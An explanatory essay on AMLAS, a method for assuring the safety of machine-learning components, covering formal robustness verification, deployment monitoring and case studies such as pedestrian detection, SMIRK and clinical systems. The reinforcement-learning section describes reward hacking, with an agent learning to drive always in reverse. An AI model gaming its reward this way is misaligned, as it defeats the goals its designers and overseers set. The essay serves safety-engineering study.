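The AMLAS verification argument has a claim for each ML safety requirement, and developers can support each claim with tests, formal proofs or both. They must also show that verification was independent of development. If they use tests, they must argue that the test data reflect the intent of the requirement and that the test computer is sufficiently like the one in the car. If they use proofs, they must argue that the mathematical property captures the requirement and that the mathematical model represents the real network and its environment.

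### What a proof covers

Picardi and colleagues give an example of formal verification in which the model must keep working on adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to make it fail. They require that a small change to any given input should not change the result. The evidence is a guarantee from an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints and can prove that none exist.

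No useful classifier can meet the requirement as they wrote it. Take an image that the model labels "stop" and change it gradually into one that it labels "give way". At some point the label changes, and the images just before and after that point are almost identical. Only a model that gave every image the same label could avoid this. Solvers therefore check regions around chosen images. For a chosen image x₀ and a limit ε, they try to prove that

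f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε,

where f(x) is the label and the double bars measure the size of the change. Such a proof does not cover images outside those regions. It can also be hard to interpret: as Hawkins and colleagues note, knowing that one image can tolerate pixel changes of up to 0.06 does little to show how the model will perform in rain.

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, address the second problem by measuring changes that drivers would recognise: haze, blur and contrast. They produce haze by mixing each pixel x with a haze colour C:

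x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC.

The haze level ε runs from 0, where the image is clear, to 1, where it is a single colour. DeepCert can find the limit by testing one level, then raising it if the label is correct or lowering it if not, halving the interval each time. For a formal proof, it uses a solver called Marabou to check whether any level from 0 to a limit p makes another label score at least as high as the correct one. If Marabou proves that no such level exists, the model labels that image correctly at every level of haze up to p.

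Testing can miss failures that the solver, Marabou, finds. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, testing put the haze limit for one image at 0.365, but Marabou found an error at 0.0723. The model gave the wrong label at some low levels of haze, was correct again by 0.18, and failed again at 0.365. The test search tried 0.5 and then 0.25, and because the label was correct at 0.25, it did not test lower levels.

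The haze results also differed from those for general pixel changes. On one German speed sign, two models tolerated the same pixel change of 0.002, but one withstood haze of 0.451 and the other only 0.225. A developer comparing the models only by pixel changes would have missed this difference.

Paterson and colleagues proved results only for haze, on small networks and 30 images per model, each 32 pixels square. The two road-sign networks among these were 81.6 and 84.7 percent accurate. They relied on testing alone for blur, contrast and their more accurate networks, which reached 98.8 percent on road signs. Robustness to haze can also be misleading. Two of the models labelled a completely hazy image as one particular speed limit, so they appeared almost unaffected by haze on signs of that type.

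In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues use DeepCert to illustrate a fog test. Average precision falls as fog increases and drops below 0.90 at ε = 0.5. They suggest that the detector is robust enough if fog never exceeds that level in normal operation. But average precision is a score for a whole set of images, so a proof that individual labels stay correct does not directly establish the average precision.

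The developers also need to convert ε into something they can measure on a road. A standard formula for uniform fog gives ε = 1 − e^(−3d/V), where d is the distance to the sign and V is the visibility. For a sign 80 metres away, ε = 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of roughly 350 metres. If visibility falls to 100 metres, ε rises to about 0.91. A car for British roads must be designed for such fog, so the developers would need to improve the detector in the illustration, or have the car slow down or stop using the detector in fog.

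### How far formal verification scales

Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that formal methods could not yet handle networks of the size used in many industrial applications. The annual competition for verification tools gives more detail. The 2025 contest had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and the 2026 contest had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The 2026 winner solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

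A large number of parameters no longer necessarily prevents verification. One 2026 benchmark used an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but it had only 18 problems, some of which allowed changes to just one pixel. For another, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with methods designed to make robustness easier to prove. Of his 60,000 checks on them, 2,994 were unfinished after 1,000 seconds each. One model classified 83.54 percent of its test images correctly, but the verification tool could prove only 66.04 percent robust to changes of 2/255 per pixel. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem".

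Formal verification is more useful when a model has a few inputs with clear physical meanings. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, uses small networks with five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft. Engineers can state a property for a range of speeds and distances, so a proof covers a set of real situations rather than small changes to a few chosen images.

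The tools can also be wrong. The fourth-placed tool in 2026 gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample, and the winner gave one, so formal verification is not always the source of "irrefutable evidence" that Picardi and colleagues described. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds. Until then, a developer could run two independent tools and investigate any disagreement.

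The 2026 benchmark closest to the stop-sign detector uses a much smaller version of YOLO and images of 52 by 52 pixels. The tools have to prove that, after small changes to an image, at least one box still identifies the same object. Such a proof could support SR1 for the chosen images, but developers would still have to test for false detections and errors in the sign's position.

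## How the patterns became AMLAS and what applying it has shown

The York group published AMLAS in February 2021. It turned the single diagram of 2020 into six linked ones, one for each stage of work: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Hawkins and colleagues kept the development log, the independent verification team, the desiderata for data, and the separate confidence arguments for the data and the model. But they moved the arguments about requirements and test results into the main safety argument, where readers are more likely to see them.

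| Item with an ACP in 2020 | What AMLAS does with it |
|---|---|
| ML safety requirements | A claim in the main argument that they are a valid translation of the system's requirements |
| Operating environment | A context box with no ACP |
| Model | An ACP, with a full pattern for the learning stage |
| Development and test data | One ACP, with a full pattern covering all the data sets |
| Verification results | A claim in the main argument for each requirement, with a full pattern beneath it |

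The operating environment received the weakest treatment, even though good test results cannot make up for a wrong description of it. Paterson and colleagues agreed in 2025 that a confidence argument for the environment may be appropriate, but they left that argument out of the diagram for clarity. A developer who only fills in the blanks will therefore not be prompted to write one.

### Scoping and requirements

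In the scoping stage, which is new, the team works out how much of the system's safety depends on the model. It starts from the system's safety requirements and decides what the component must do, in terms that would also apply to conventional software. The requirements on the model can be less strict if the system has a backup, such as a clinician who independently checks every scan in cancer screening. The team must still allow for people's tendency to trust automated advice too much.

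The environment includes how an organisation works. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of models that predict deaths among Covid-19 patients in intensive care. The models' results are highly sensitive to admission criteria, which differ between hospitals and change with demand for beds.

The scoping diagram contains an explicit assumption that engineers have already identified the right safety requirements for the component. The safety case for the whole system has to justify that assumption.

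In the next stage, the team translates these requirements into measurable ones for the model and justifies the translation in writing. It can ask domain experts to review the result, and it can also simulate a system whose component meets the new requirements to check whether the system stays safe. Simulation seems the better check where it is practical, because it can reveal that a requirement is too weak before anyone trains a model. Some requirements cannot be fully translated. For instance, a model's response time depends on the hardware, so the team has to pass that requirement back to the system's engineers.

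### Deployment and monitoring

The 2021 deployment pattern has branches for integration and operation. For integration, the team runs the complete system through realistic scenarios, such as changing lanes or stopping at a red light. If the team uses a simulator, it must argue that the simulator is realistic enough. Simulators often represent sensor noise poorly, so Hawkins and colleagues prefer tests on the real system where practical.

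The team predicts how the model will go wrong in operation and records these predictions in an erroneous behaviour log. The team then argues that the system will detect these errors and respond acceptably. If a pedestrian disappears from the detector's output for a few frames, the car can assume the person is still there. If the developers built the detector for daylight, the car can measure the light and hand control to the driver when it gets too dark. Handing over control transfers the risk to a driver who may not be paying attention, so the team needs evidence about drivers as well as light sensors.

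The 2025 version replaces the log with a list of deployment assumptions about the hardware, software and expected inputs. In the stop-sign example, the model is trained with one software library, but the car's computer needs a lighter one that stores the weights less precisely. The developers must therefore repeat the verification tests on the car's computer.

This change left the 2025 diagram with no claim about how the car handles a detector that misses a few percent of signs in clear weather, because those misses violate no deployment assumption. Paterson and colleagues call for recovery mechanisms in their text, but a team using the new diagram would be wise to keep the 2021 claims about detecting errors and responding to them.

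Paterson and colleagues put more emphasis on monitoring throughout the system's life and distinguish two kinds. In online monitoring, the system checks the model's performance against its safety requirements during use and switches to another component or mode if performance falls too far. This is difficult because a car that has missed a stop sign has no label to reveal the mistake, so it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as inputs unlike the training data or low confidence in the model's output. In offline monitoring, people look for changes in the environment or the organisation that make the requirements themselves unsuitable.

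A hospital system shows why offline monitoring matters. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill, White and colleagues, 2025) applies AMLAS to software that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer. According to Paterson and colleagues, problems during deployment led to a review of the original hazard analysis, which had missed some hazards. One missed hazard was that the software could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The software would pass a test of its classifications in such a case, but a pathologist who relied on the marked area could underestimate the extent of the cancer.

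Hospitals can look for such problems by introducing software gradually. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* describes a study of 1,613 cases at three NHS sites. Pathologists had help from a system called Paige Prostate in 1,049 of them. After a baseline phase without AI, there were two phases in which pathologists made their own diagnosis and locked their report before seeing the system's output. The study team recorded disagreements, and the pathologists authorised the final report only after these were settled. The study did not test AMLAS, but its design fits the controlled trials that Hawkins and colleagues recommend.

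### Pedestrians at a crossing

York's 2020 process had its first detailed trial before AMLAS existed. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues from Bosch and York applied it to a self-driving car approaching a crossing in Britain in daylight. They required the detector to identify pedestrians when the car was 50 metres from the crossing. It had to place them within 50 centimetres of their true position and could miss them in no more than one frame in five.

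The 50-metre figure shows why a translation needs a written justification. Gauerhof and colleagues assumed a speed of 60 kilometres per hour and braking that reduces it by 20 kilometres per hour each second. They wrote that the car would need around 50 metres to stop, but at that rate it would need only 25. The longer distance is safer and may include reaction time, but a reviewer can't tell whether it does.

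The team then wrote 14 requirements for the data and checked JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe, against them. They judged that it clearly met only two, both about the camera. The videos contained no British pelican crossings, no fog and no people with disabilities, and most of the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. Gauerhof and colleagues also found too little information about how the labels had been checked.

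Even one of the two passes is doubtful. The team wrote the image format requirement partly because lenses differ in distortion and other faults, but they passed JAAD because the cameras' resolution was compatible. They later note that the videos came from consumer cameras, not the kind normally used in autonomous vehicles.

They also trained a detector on JAAD and measured its log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of false-alarm rates. The rate was 29 percent for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall. Among unobstructed pedestrians, it was 47 percent for those between 50 and 75 pixels tall and 7 percent for those between 200 and 400 pixels. Small figures are usually distant, and distant pedestrians matter most for the 50-metre requirement. They could not test the one-in-five rule because they lacked the necessary software pipeline.

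The trial showed that the data were not good enough and produced a list of what to collect. Gauerhof and colleagues were not surprised that a public data set fell short, but a developer who looked only at average accuracy could have missed many of these gaps.

AMLAS reuses several requirements from this study, including the 50-metre rule, the 50-centimetre limit and the need for a representative camera position. It also takes a rule that Gauerhof and colleagues wrote for the data labels, that the box around a pedestrian may be at most 10 percent larger than necessary, and applies it to the model's output. AMLAS cites the study for an example requirement of 0.93 accuracy, but that figure does not appear in the study.

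### SMIRK, a safety case from outside York

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) took that 93 percent figure from the AMLAS example, made it a requirement for their own system, and checked it empirically. They describe their work as the first comprehensive use of AMLAS independent of its authors, although the York team gave them a workshop.

SMIRK is an emergency braking system for a simulated car on a country road, with at most one pedestrian in each scene. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, a YOLO detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, called the safety cage, rejects images unlike the training data so that the car does not brake for a cone or a cube. Even this simple system required 34 artefacts, including documents, data sets and test results. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop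 the model tested it on 208,884 new images.

| Measure on the verification data | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

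The safety cage reduced false detections enough to meet the limit, but it also rejected real pedestrians, raising misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. It was so unreliable at close range that the team turned it off for objects less than 10 metres away. Other teams that plan to rely on online monitoring should expect similar trade-offs and measure them.

The last row of the table contains a discrepancy. The written requirement allows two or more misses in up to 1 percent of sequences, but the team judged the results against a limit of 3 percent. With the safety cage, SMIRK met the 3 percent limit but not the 1 percent limit in the requirement. Borg and colleagues still reported that SMIRK met this requirement, although they had formally inspected the requirements and data documents.

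The overall scores also didn't show that SMIRK had trouble with pedestrians at the edge of the picture. In 1,031 images, the box around the pedestrian touched the edge, usually because the person was entering or leaving the camera's view. SMIRK with its safety cage missed the pedestrian in 226 of these, or 22 percent. The team recorded the problem in its erroneous behaviour log, as AMLAS requires.

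The team next ran the whole system through 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, selected from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. Both counted as passes because the test required only that SMIRK start braking. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car was still travelling at 15.99 metres per second when it hit them. Hard braking would normally reduce a car's speed by several metres per second in the roughly one second before the collision, so an assessor would want to know why this car barely slowed.

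SMIRK did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with cones, cubes and other simple shapes. But the simulation contained only objects the team had put there, so these tests provide little evidence about false alarms on a real road. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

They also found that companies were very reluctant to attach their names to anything that might suggest liability. To keep the project going, the team removed most of the record of which partner contributed what. In a real safety case, removing this information would make it harder for an assessor to check that the testers were independent.

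### Evidence of use and evidence of benefit

Paterson and colleagues describe the use of AMLAS for the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Scoping and requirements were the hardest stages, because clinicians, developers and safety engineers first had to agree on which treatments were unsafe. Another team applied all six stages to a satellite system for wildfire alerts. Its argument centres on two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one. York researchers took part in both projects and in the prostate study.

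These cases show that teams can follow AMLAS and that it can help them find problems. None compares a system built with AMLAS to a similar one built without it, so there is still no direct evidence that AMLAS makes systems safer. A careful team might have found the gaps in JAAD without it. Paterson and colleagues are running more case studies, but these will examine whether the method is feasible, whether it produces a clear safety case, and how that case fits into the safety case for the whole system. A more informative trial would give several teams the same component with deliberate faults, have half the teams use AMLAS, and count the faults each team found.

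There is better evidence that official bodies have taken an interest. Paterson and colleagues list three publications that AMLAS has supported:

- the English NHS's supplementary guidance on using AMLAS in healthcare
- the "Biscuit Book" on assuring AI and autonomous systems, from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl)
- ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles.

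The NHS guidance is the most direct example of uptake because it aims to help people use AMLAS itself. The list does not show how many manufacturers have built a safety case using AMLAS.

### Reinforcement learning and general-purpose AI

AMLAS is mainly for offline supervised learning, in which training ends before the model is used. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards or penalties. The agent produces its own data as it learns, so the team has no fixed training set to check.

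*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the three data sets in AMLAS with plans for training, internal testing and verification. The verification team keeps its plan hidden from the developers. The four desiderata for data now apply to the simulator and the training plan. The simulator must reproduce the physics accurately, cover the operating environment and provide inputs like those from the real sensors. The training plan must make the agent explore widely and return to situations where it needs more practice.

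Developers using this version, called AMLAS-RL, must also record the reward function, the formula that determines the agent's rewards. An agent may earn rewards in a way its designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. For example, a delivery vehicle might learn to always drive in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load.

Imrie and colleagues tested their method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its destination before running out of energy in at least 60 percent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and keep its collision rate at or below 10 percent. In 500 random trials, it reached the destination in 60.8 percent and averaged 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. In 250 trials that began near the obstacle, it reached the destination in 57.6 percent and averaged 23.5 steps in unsafe zones. The team concluded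 that the vehicle did not meet its requirements when it started near the obstacle and advised returning to the data stage.

The difficult trials were useful, but the random trials did not establish that the vehicle meets its requirements. Its success rate of 60.8 percent over 500 trials is compatible with a true rate of roughly 56 to 65 percent, which could be below the required 60 percent. Its average of 15.5 steps does not show that every mission stayed within the limit of 20.

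Imrie and colleagues also checked a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle. Their printed formulas swap two outcomes, so they require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60 percent of missions and reach its goal in at most 10 percent. This is probably a misprint, because the reported results agree with the tests. AMLAS requires developers to justify each formal property against the original requirement, which is meant to catch this kind of mistake.

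Large language models differ more from the components the original method was designed for. Paterson and colleagues state that they are mainly concerned with traditional components, such as image classifiers, and not with generative AI. A team using AMLAS needs to know the component's task and the conditions it will operate in. The team can specify these for a language model that sorts hospital letters, but not for a general-purpose assistant that people may use for almost anything.

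*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli, Hawkins, Paterson and others, covers both special-purpose and general-purpose AI. BIG stands for balanced (it considers safety alongside ethical issues such as privacy and fairness), integrated (it connects the technical and social parts of the case) and grounded (it builds on established safety practice). AMLAS supplies the part about models with a specific purpose. For general-purpose models, developers also have to consider dangerous behaviours that emerge from the models' broader abilities, and the hazard analysis of a single product can't identify all of these.
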